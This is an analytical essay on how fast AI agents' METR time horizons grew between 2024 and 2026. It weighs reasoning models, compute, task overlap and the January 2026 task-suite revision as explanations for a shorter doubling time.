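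The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before o3, has a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, although the paper put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. It failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, which pulled the fitted curve down. If the curve understates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, it may exaggerate the jump to o3.

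### From o3 to GPT-5

Early commenters on o3 saw a fast trend. One commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* wrote that the horizon had been doubling every 3.5 months over the past year. At that pace, it would reach 16 hours in another twelve months, and METR would no longer be able to measure it with HCAST. Another commenter was surprised that Daniel Kokotajlo's prediction of ever shorter doubling times looked right so soon.

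The participant who made the 16-hour calculation also guessed that the horizon would double every three or four months on well-defined tasks that a program can score, because developers can train models directly on them, but would keep doubling every seven months on more realistic work. METR's suite could not test this guess because a program scores all of its tasks.

Results over the next three months were less dramatic. Claude Opus 4 had a slightly shorter time horizon than o3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model, had a horizon of only 39 minutes. A reader in tdko's thread thought Opus 4 looked more consistent with the slower trend from before reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought. Neither model set a record, so neither affects the trend line, but their results showed that other companies could not yet easily match o3.

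When GPT-5 came out in August, tdko compared its 80% horizon with a line on a graph from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The line reached four hours by the end of 2025, while METR had put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, with an interval of 8 to 65 minutes. tdko took this as strong evidence against the line. One of the forecasters behind the scenario replied that the line was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's central trajectory.

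Ryan Greenblatt gave the most detailed assessment that August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on AI safety. He estimated these doubling times on METR's tasks:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | about 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9 times |
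| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | 6.5 times |

Simple arithmetic gives similar results. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon rose from 39 to 137 minutes, a doubling every 135 days. His figure for 2024 is close to the 180 days between the GPT-4 update and o1, so it appears to include the slow first months that the 143-day fit leaves out. This is probably why the two estimates for that year differ by six weeks.

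Greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, a smaller speedup than he had thought plausible. Earlier in the year he had seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August, if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and succeeded with larger training runs. Both had happened to some extent, but without a very large jump in the horizon.

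Greenblatt also thought the data fitted a one-time jump at o3, followed by growth close to the old rate. Growth between o3 and GPT-5 was at a rate of one doubling every 197 days, which supports that reading. He dated models by their public release, which puts o3 in 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, and using that date would move the jump into 2024 and make growth in 2025 much slower.

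For the next two years he expected a doubling time of about 170 days, and a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He saw about a one in four chance of an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, which would have required a doubling every 96 days.

### Back to seven months, until Opus 4.5

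In an interview with AXRP in late September, METR's David Rein still gave the doubling time as seven months, the long-run figure, and put the horizon of current models at about two hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months to reach two hours, they would have been 15 minutes in December 2023 and 30 minutes in July 2024. The longest horizons METR had measured for models available at those dates were 8.6 and 18 minutes, so growth since then had been faster than one doubling every seven months.

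Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, had a shorter time horizon than GPT-5. One participant in tdko's thread, who had predicted that growth would soon level off, concluded that the faster exponential "did not hold up". Another objected that this compared different companies' models. Horizons rose from 68 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4 to 113 with Sonnet 4.5, and from 92 minutes with OpenAI's o3 to 137 with GPT-5. Within each company, that is a doubling roughly every six months, a little faster than the old trend but considerably slower than a doubling every four months.

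GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed on November 19. METR described it as on-trend, and some observers concluded that the horizon had returned to doubling every seven months after the faster growth that ended with o3. The first reported figures suggest an even slower pace. The horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is 0.8 doublings in seven months, or one doubling in nearly nine months.

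Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, but its result did not appear until December 19, according to METR's list of updates. METR runs a model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and then checks for cheating, faulty tasks and runs with too small a budget. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. So for several weeks after the release, people discussed a slowdown without the result that would change their minds.

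Hardly anyone in these discussions had expected the result. The participant who compared models within each company had guessed that an Opus 4.5 might match GPT-5, but Opus 4.5's horizon was twice as long. At Greenblatt's 170 days per doubling, the best horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 34 minutes by late November. Opus 4.5 exceeded that by a third. In 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the model had been significantly above his expectations. He put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, down from his estimate of about 4.5 months before the autumn releases.

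### A jump or a steeper slope

By December there were enough results to compare two explanations. One is that o3 was a one-time jump, after which the horizon grew at the old rate, doubling every 207 days. The other is that the horizon kept doubling every four months. Starting from o3's 92 minutes, they predict different horizons for the later record-setting models.

| Model | Predicted after a one-time jump | Predicted at four months per doubling | First reported |
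|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 14 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 16 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 hours 13 minutes | 5 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |

GPT-5 fits the one-time jump almost exactly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls short of both predictions, while Opus 4.5 is much closer to the faster one. But if the starting point is the revised paper's 110 minutes for o3, the predictions for Opus 4.5 become 3 hours 51 minutes and 6 hours 28 minutes, and its measured horizon is about halfway between them. For each model, both predictions fall within the confidence interval.

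The evidence against the original trend was stronger. o3's horizon was about twice as long as the long-run line predicted. The line predicted a horizon of around 80 minutes in August, and GPT-5's was 1.7 times that. For November it predicted just under two hours, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 1.4 times that level and Opus 4.5 reached 2.5 times. o3's result is therefore hard to dismiss as luck, although an error in the human times for long tasks could have raised all four horizons.

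The doubling time since early 2024 was probably shorter than seven months. Estimates ranged from under four months to about six, depending on which models were used as the first and last data points. It was also unclear whether Opus 4.5 marked a second one-time jump or a return to a steady, faster pace.

Testing more models alone would not have settled this, because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons take people eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was more than twice that. METR was already building longer tasks and improving the existing ones.

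## Why the pace may have changed in 2024

Reasoning models are the most common explanation for why estimates of the doubling time fell from seven months to about four, but the dates match only loosely. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, followed by o1 in December and o3 in April 2025, and the estimates fell over roughly the same period. However, statistical fits tend to place the start of faster growth in spring 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, was well ahead of earlier models by that summer.

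### What reinforcement learning adds to an agent

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge body of text. To turn it into a reasoning model, developers have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out its working at length, and when an attempt succeeds, training makes similar working more likely. *Teaching AI to reason*, an introduction for general readers, argues that a shortage of data limits training on human text but not this approach.

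Habits such as checking an intermediate result, dropping an approach that isn't working, or running a command to test a guess help with many kinds of problem, and an agent needs them to get through a long task. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better use of tools. Consistent with this, o1 rarely repeated failed actions in their sample of failed runs, unlike GPT-4. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because the two models differ in other ways too.

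A modest gain in reliability, such as from better error recovery, could greatly lengthen an agent's time horizon. Suppose an agent makes a fatal mistake on 5% of its steps. It has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 13 or 14 steps. If it learns to notice and repair half of those mistakes, its horizon doubles to about 27 steps at the same success rate. On a question with a single step, the same improvement would only raise its success rate from 95% to 97.5%. This example is simplified, since real tasks are not chains of equally risky steps.

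### A break in April 2024, five months before o1-preview

The best-known evidence from outside METR comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They put 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. For each model m and benchmark b, they assume

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

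where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark, and σ is the same logistic function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because different models take overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can compare models that never took the same test. Release dates play no part in it. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

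Ho and colleagues look for a change of pace by fitting a line with one bend to the scores over time of models that were the most capable at their release. They place the bend at the date that best fits the data, and count it as an acceleration if the slope afterward is at least twice the slope before. In simulations with moderate noise, this procedure detected a real doubling of speed within two to three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

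On the real data, the bend falls in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, or 1.95 times. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one unit apart. The increase is just short of the researchers' threshold, and because of the false-alarm rate, they recommend investigating such results further. They also fitted a conversion from capability to time horizon, in which each unit multiplies the horizon by about 40. This gives doubling times of 6.4 months before the bend and 3.3 months after it. Those figures are close to METR's, but the conversion was fitted to METR's horizons, so only the change in slope is separate evidence.

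Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the analysis with ECI data up to December 2025. The best-fitting break in the trend is on 8 April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends three weeks before o1-preview was released.

One analysis of METR's horizons gives a similar result, but another puts the change later. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, fits two joined lines to the record-setting models and finds that growth sped up in early 2024. When its author repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models, the median date was late April 2024, and 90% of the dates fell between January 2023 and May 2024. Epoch AI dates the change in METR's horizons to October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterward.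 A commenter on the LessWrong post who had worked with such fits warned that the date of the change is usually unstable.

The early date is less of a problem for the reasoning explanation than it seems, because these fits require the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, joined lines can't reproduce the jump, so the best fit starts the steeper line too early.

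In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models, without requiring the lines to meet. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The reasoning line is nearly five points higher in mid-September 2024. The two lines cross, if extended backward, in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out. A jump in September could therefore make the trend appear to break in the spring.

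Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the explanations more fairly by testing eight curves, including a single line, a line with one bend, several smooth accelerations, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. Separate lines predicted best overall on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. On those three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

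The LessWrong author also came to favor the reasoning explanation after fitting separate lines to METR's data. But Epoch AI found that other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well. Within a few months in 2024, developers also used more reinforcement learning, models began writing out long reasoning, and models used more computing power to answer each question, so the trend data can't separate the effects of these changes.

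### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the pause after GPT-4

If reasoning models caused the change, models not trained to reason should have kept improving at the old pace. The table shows the scores from Epoch AI's September update alongside METR's time horizons.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 126.5 | 6.4 minutes |
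| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | 18 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | No | 134.3 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 147.1 | 110 minutes |

The non-reasoning models seem to contradict the explanation. They gained 11 points on the ECI between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5, which were released almost exactly a year apart. That is closer to the reasoning models' trend of 14 points a year than to the non-reasoning trend of 6 points a year. On METR's tasks, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a longer horizon than o1-preview, a reasoning model released a month earlier.

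The measured pace depends on the starting point, as it did in METR's 2024 estimate. GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that Claude 3 Opus, nearly a year later, scored only 0.3 points higher. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8 points higher than GPT-4 after 19 months, a gain of 5 points a year. Its time horizon was about seven times as long as GPT-4's, or one doubling every seven months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore a rapid improvement on the level of early 2024, but it only returned the series to its earlier trend.

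The growth after the October Sonnet is harder to explain as catching up. The horizon rose from 29 minutes for that model to 110 minutes for o3 in under six months, doubling about every three months. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, also scored five points lower on the ECI than o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. The evidence that reasoning models sped up growth is therefore stronger from December 2024 onward than for the spring and summer, when the fitted breaks occur.

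Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not be a clean comparison. It was unusually good at software engineering for its time, and a commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* recalled that some people suspected Anthropic had already trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. If so, the important change was this kind of training, and long written reasoning was only its most visible result. That would also help explain a faster pace before September 2024. However, the suspicion is based on the model's performance, not on any account of how Anthropic trained it.

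### Horizons without written reasoning

Another way to test the explanation is to measure how fast models improve when they cannot write out their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. Without a chain of thought ("CoT"), a model has to answer immediately, so it does all its work on the problem inside the network.

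Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes under these conditions. This kind of horizon had been doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with eightfold at four months per doubling. The ability to solve problems immediately was thus improving somewhat more slowly than the old seven-month pace, even while horizons on METR's tasks were growing much faster. One would expect this if much of the recent gain came from better use of written reasoning.

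The two rates are not strictly comparable. Greenblatt's problems are mathematical, METR's are mostly software tasks, and he used a language model to estimate how long people would need for each problem. The immediate answers also depend on the prompt, since they improved substantially when the prompt repeated the problem.

The test also removes more than reinforcement learning added, because GPT-4 could already write out intermediate steps when it worked as an agent. The gap between the two rates therefore covers everything models gain from working in steps, including tool use. Isolating the effect of the training would require comparing models that share the same underlying network and are allowed to write the same amount, where only some were trained to reason.

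### Did computing power grow faster?

Computing power is the obvious rival explanation, because so much else in AI depends on it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that the algorithms improve through compute spent on experiments. In this model, if compute and horizons have both grown at steady exponential rates, those rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

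The researchers also looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope fitted both families well (R² = 0.91). The researchers estimated most of these horizons from other benchmarks and don't regard the result as decisive.

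If this model is right, growth in compute would have had to speed up too. OpenAI's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. For compute to explain a drop in doubling time from seven months to four, OpenAI's compute would have had to go from roughly tripling each year to growing eightfold each year. The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues assembled show no such change and follow an approximately straight line on a logarithmic scale.

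Growth in total compute therefore seems to explain the long-run trend well, but faster compute growth seems a poor explanation for the change in pace. The model assumes that the horizon grows steadily, so it was not built to explain an acceleration. The compute estimates also leave out the computing power that models use when answering, which rose sharply with reasoning models, and don't show how developers divided training compute between predicting text and reinforcement learning.

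### A gain that may happen only once

That division is central to the argument that the faster pace is temporary. Reinforcement learning started from a tiny share of training compute, so developers could scale it up quickly without spending much more overall.

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to train a model to predict text and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning compute tenfold, to 10 units, raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100, five and a half times as much. After the first two increases, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the total.

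Developers seem to have moved quickly through the early increases in reinforcement learning that needed little compute. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as on the earlier stage of training. For Grok 4, which xAI released three months after o3, it estimates between 10% and 100%, the higher figure being implied by a slide at the launch. These are rough guesses from outside the companies. Grok 4's horizon is only a fifth longer than o3's, which would suggest modest returns from the extra training if the higher figure is right, although the two models came from different companies.

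On this account, growth should fall back toward one doubling every seven months once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. Horizons would still keep the gain from the faster period, which after two years of doubling every four months would make them about six times as long as under the old trend. People who expect this slowdown have generally predicted it for 2026 or 2027.

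The ECI has shown no slowdown in the first part of that period. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models, which had reached 165.8 by then. METR's horizons have not slowed either, and their growth may have sped up again after October 2025. These results count against an early end to the gains from reinforcement learning, but they don't refute the argument about budgets. Developers might have found other improvements just as those gains became more expensive, or the limit might be further away than the rough estimates for Grok 4 suggest.

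### Training on similar tasks

Models may also have improved mainly on the sort of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks. Those that take people roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine learning projects, which AI companies want their models to do well. OpenAI has said that it trains its Codex models for such skills. A company could buy or generate similar tasks for training. Only 14 of METR's tasks are in the one-to-four-hour range, so solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

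The post suggests that companies' ordinary commercial priorities would improve their results on METR's graph, and it doesn't accuse them of aiming for that. The reverse may have happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the six two-to-four-hour tasks it failed were cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training for them because the skill is dangerous.

The author also argued that METR's logistic curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. A METR employee replied in the comments that other curves also give an exponential trend. The employee thought the trend arises because the lengths of METR's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader had estimated the horizons without assuming a particular curve and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The author accepted that the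 choice of curve probably didn't matter, but still thought the overlap with companies' priorities was important. A METR researcher who had worked on the original paper agreed that people read too much into such a small and particular set of tasks.

Deliberate imitation of the tasks is unlikely to explain the change in 2024, because the paper describing HCAST came out only in March 2025. Overlapping priorities could explain it, and the evidence for this is suggestive. All three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration depend heavily on programming or mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code without external tools, and recent training has not focused on this setting. But the data includes only about a year of models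 from before the reasoning era, so a change of pace would be hard to see.

This limits the reasoning explanation more than it competes with it. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result, so it should produce faster progress on such tasks. A model that gets better at them has really improved, but we can't safely assume that horizons have grown equally fast in work that is harder to score.

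### Could both measures share the same distortion?

The acceleration in the ECI seems to confirm the one in METR's time horizons, since the ECI uses different benchmarks and doesn't rely on how long tasks take humans. But both measures combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones, and sceptics argue that combining them could produce an apparent acceleration in each.

The concern about the ECI is that its benchmarks changed along with the models. New tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared just as developers began training for those skills. If such tests count for more among recent models, the scale shifts toward measuring what reasoning models do best, and the models seem to improve faster. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning. More than half of the benchmarks they list came out in or after April 2024,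 the month of the break. Earlier models can take the newer tests too, but weak models score so low on them that the results barely show how far apart those models are.

METR's original suite combines very short SWAA questions with longer HCAST tasks. An HCAST task requires many steps to go right, so a small improvement at each step can turn failure into success, while the same improvement hardly shows on single-step questions. Models improving at a constant rate would then seem to speed up as the measurement shifted from SWAA to HCAST. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

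The timing is a problem for this argument. GPT-4 already answered 98% of the SWAA questions correctly in March 2023, so the leading models had passed the join between SWAA and HCAST about a year before the date usually given for the break. The join may have made growth before 2023 look too slow, which would exaggerate the contrast with later growth. But it can't easily explain a change between early and late 2024, when nearly all the progress was on HCAST. Epoch AI also found the acceleration in METR's horizons using only models from 2023 onward.

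Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. This fits the dates better, because the leading models crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024. Horizons should then have grown unusually fast while models were in that range and more slowly afterward, but the fastest growth came as models left it, between the October Sonnet's 29 minutes and o3's 110.

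## January 2026: a larger task suite shortens the estimate

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced TH1, the task suite it had used since March 2025, with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. On the new suite, the time horizon of frontier models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. The estimated doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

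| Period | Old suite (TH1) | Growth per year | New suite (TH1.1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6 times | 196 days (early models from TH1) | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. METR gave none for the estimates since 2024 or for the whole-period estimate on the new suite.

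The starting date affects the estimate at least as much as the task suite does. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 196 to 165 days if the trend starts in 2023, and to 109 days if it starts in 2024. The new tasks shorten both the 165-day and 109-day estimates by about a fifth. For the trend since 2023, the new suite raises the number of doublings per year by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. METR describes this progress as 20% more rapid, but 20% is the reduction in the doubling time.

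The drop from 165 to 131 days shows how much the measured pace depends on the tasks. It is not itself evidence that AI progress sped up, because both estimates cover the same period and mostly the same models.

### What changed in the suite

All 73 added tasks come from HCAST, the set that already supplied most of the longer tasks. METR had left them out of the original suite, and they later passed its quality checks. METR also removed 15 tasks, 13 from HCAST and two from RE-Bench, and kept all 66 very short SWAA questions.

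METR also updated 53 of the 155 tasks that it kept. It changed the definition of 27, the human time of 13, and both for another 13. Most of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without doing the work. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new suite, are unchanged from the old one.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 50 task families in the old data and 79 in the new. That is a 58% increase, compared with 34% for the number of tasks. New families narrow the confidence intervals more than extra tasks in existing families do.

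The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which helped most in measuring the strongest models. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one, but the interval still runs from just under three hours to just over twelve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the new suite as nearly saturated, so the gain in range was short-lived.

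METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of all tasks in the new suite had no usable human times, often because too few people had succeeded. In the old suite, the share was about 12%.

### Why the long-run estimate stayed at 196 days

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had estimates for on the new suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR had no new results for any model from before 2023, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold.

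To get a trend for the whole period, METR fitted one line through the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new horizons for later models. The doubling time was within a day of the old one.

This result was almost inevitable, because the three oldest models have the most influence on the slope and their horizons did not change. The average date of the frontier models in the stitched series is around the end of 2023, almost exactly when the November 2023 update of GPT-4 came out, so even a large drop in that model's horizon lowers the line without tilting it. In a trend that starts in 2023, the same model is near the start, where a lower horizon makes the line steeper.

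The agreement at 196 days therefore doesn't show that the two suites measure the same pace. The stitched points also fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones, as expected if the later part of the series had become steeper and the early part hadn't changed.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day figure as an input to a model of AI progress, on the grounds that the period since 2023 better represents AI systems that people use for research. It attributes the interval of 162 to 223 days to the new suite, but METR calculated that interval on the old one.

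### Where the faster slope came from

The table shows the models for which METR published old and new horizons side by side.

| Model | Released | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | New 95% interval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (update) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 to 7.5 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 | +7% |
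| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | 58 to 170 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 | +11% |

The earliest horizons fell and the later ones rose, which makes the trend line steeper. Most of the new values are still within the old confidence intervals. The exception is the GPT-4 update, whose new value is outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. All the new values are from January. In March, METR corrected a fitting error, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

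The post-2023 slope is steeper on the new suite mainly because the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell, and less because those of recent models rose. Multiplying the change in the logarithm of a model's horizon by the distance between its release date and the average release date gives an estimate of its contribution. By this estimate, the two GPT-4 versions account for about 60% of the change in slope, and o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 together for about a quarter. Most of the rest comes from GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from about nine minutes to five.

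The new horizons also change the shape of the trend. On the old suite, the horizon grew by more than half in the eight months between the two versions of GPT-4, but on the new suite it barely changed. This makes the slow period after GPT-4 look flatter and the growth that followed look steeper.

Growth after o3, however, looks slower on the new suite. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 158 days, compared with every 137 days on the old suite. More of that growth also now comes from GPT-5. Its horizon is 77% above o3's on the new suite, and Opus 4.5's is 50% above GPT-5's, whereas on the old suite GPT-5 was a modest advance and Opus 4.5 doubled GPT-5's horizon. The jump that revived talk of a four-month doubling time in December was partly a product of the old suite, which had few tasks near GPT-5's horizon and probably understated it.

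The GPT-4 horizons are fragile for a different reason. They lie in a range where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a small change in an agent's results can move the 50% point a long way. When Nguyen and Fithian refitted the new suite's data with a curve that allows for this, the horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range changed substantially, some to values outside METR's 95% intervals. The choice of curve hardly affected the horizons of the strongest models. The points that steepened the slope most are therefore among the least reliably measured.

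### Tasks or testing software?

METR changed its testing software at the same time as the tasks, moving from Vivaria, a system it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move could have affected the results because agents ran with somewhat different scaffolds and prompts.

To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems and three of them on the new tasks in both. The table shows the horizons in minutes. The last figure for Opus 4.5 comes from the main results.

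| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

The new tasks explain the whole increase in the horizons of o3 and Opus 4.5. When both task suites are run in Vivaria, o3's horizon is 23% longer on the new tasks than on the old. Both models had shorter horizons on the old tasks in Inspect than in Vivaria, so the change of software can't have raised their estimates. METR ran the original GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so the new software didn't cause its 35% fall.

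METR also compared average scores task by task. Two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR takes as a sign that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Only three individual tasks showed a significant difference, and METR found no systematic pattern among the outliers. It concluded that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes.

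That is a fair summary for most models, but not for GPT-4o, which is near the start of the series that begins in 2024. On the old tasks, switching from Vivaria to Inspect shortened its horizon by a third. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 113 days on the old tasks in Vivaria, every 102 days on the old tasks in Inspect, and every 93 days on the new tasks in Inspect. By this comparison, the change of software accounts for about half of the drop in doubling time. The true share may well be lower, because on the new tasks the switch shortened GPT-4o's horizon by only about a minute.

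These tests did not include GPT-5 or the GPT-4 update, so nobody outside METR can tell how much of the two largest revisions came from the tasks and how much from the software. The software cut GPT-4o's horizon by a third on the old tasks, and the new tasks cut the original GPT-4's by a third. If the software had also cut the GPT-4 update's horizon by a third, and the new tasks had cut a third of what remained, the combined fall would be close to the 57% observed. This is only a guess based on two similar models.

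Separate evidence suggests that the horizons of strong models don't depend much on the scaffold. For a February note, METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the new tasks with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their own models. METR normally used simpler scaffolds. One, ReAct, is a loop in which the agent acts and looks at the result. In another, Triframe, copies of the model propose and rate several actions before the agent takes one.

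Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in 14.5% of samples. Neither difference is statistically significant. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), its time horizon in Claude Code barely changed.

### A different mix of tasks

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so produce a slightly different trend. It added whichever tasks were ready and good enough, without a strict rule to keep the mix constant. It considers the new suite better overall, enough to justify a small change in what the horizon measures.

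GPT-4's estimated horizon fell in the revision, which suggests that tasks of a few minutes became harder for AI relative to the time people need. Tasks of several hours seem to have become easier, since GPT-5's horizon rose. Adding, removing or updating tasks could each have caused these shifts, and METR did not separate their effects. For example, updating a task's human time changes its recorded length even if the agents' results on it stay the same.

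The main alternative explanation is chance in the choice of tasks. METR warns against testing this by comparing the new estimate of 131 days with the old interval of 129 to 211 days, although the estimate is just inside it. Each interval shows how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but most tasks in the new suite come from the old one. Zhao also notes that the two sets of data are not independent replications. If the shared tasks happen to exaggerate growth, they do so in both estimates, so the estimates should differ by less than the intervals suggest.

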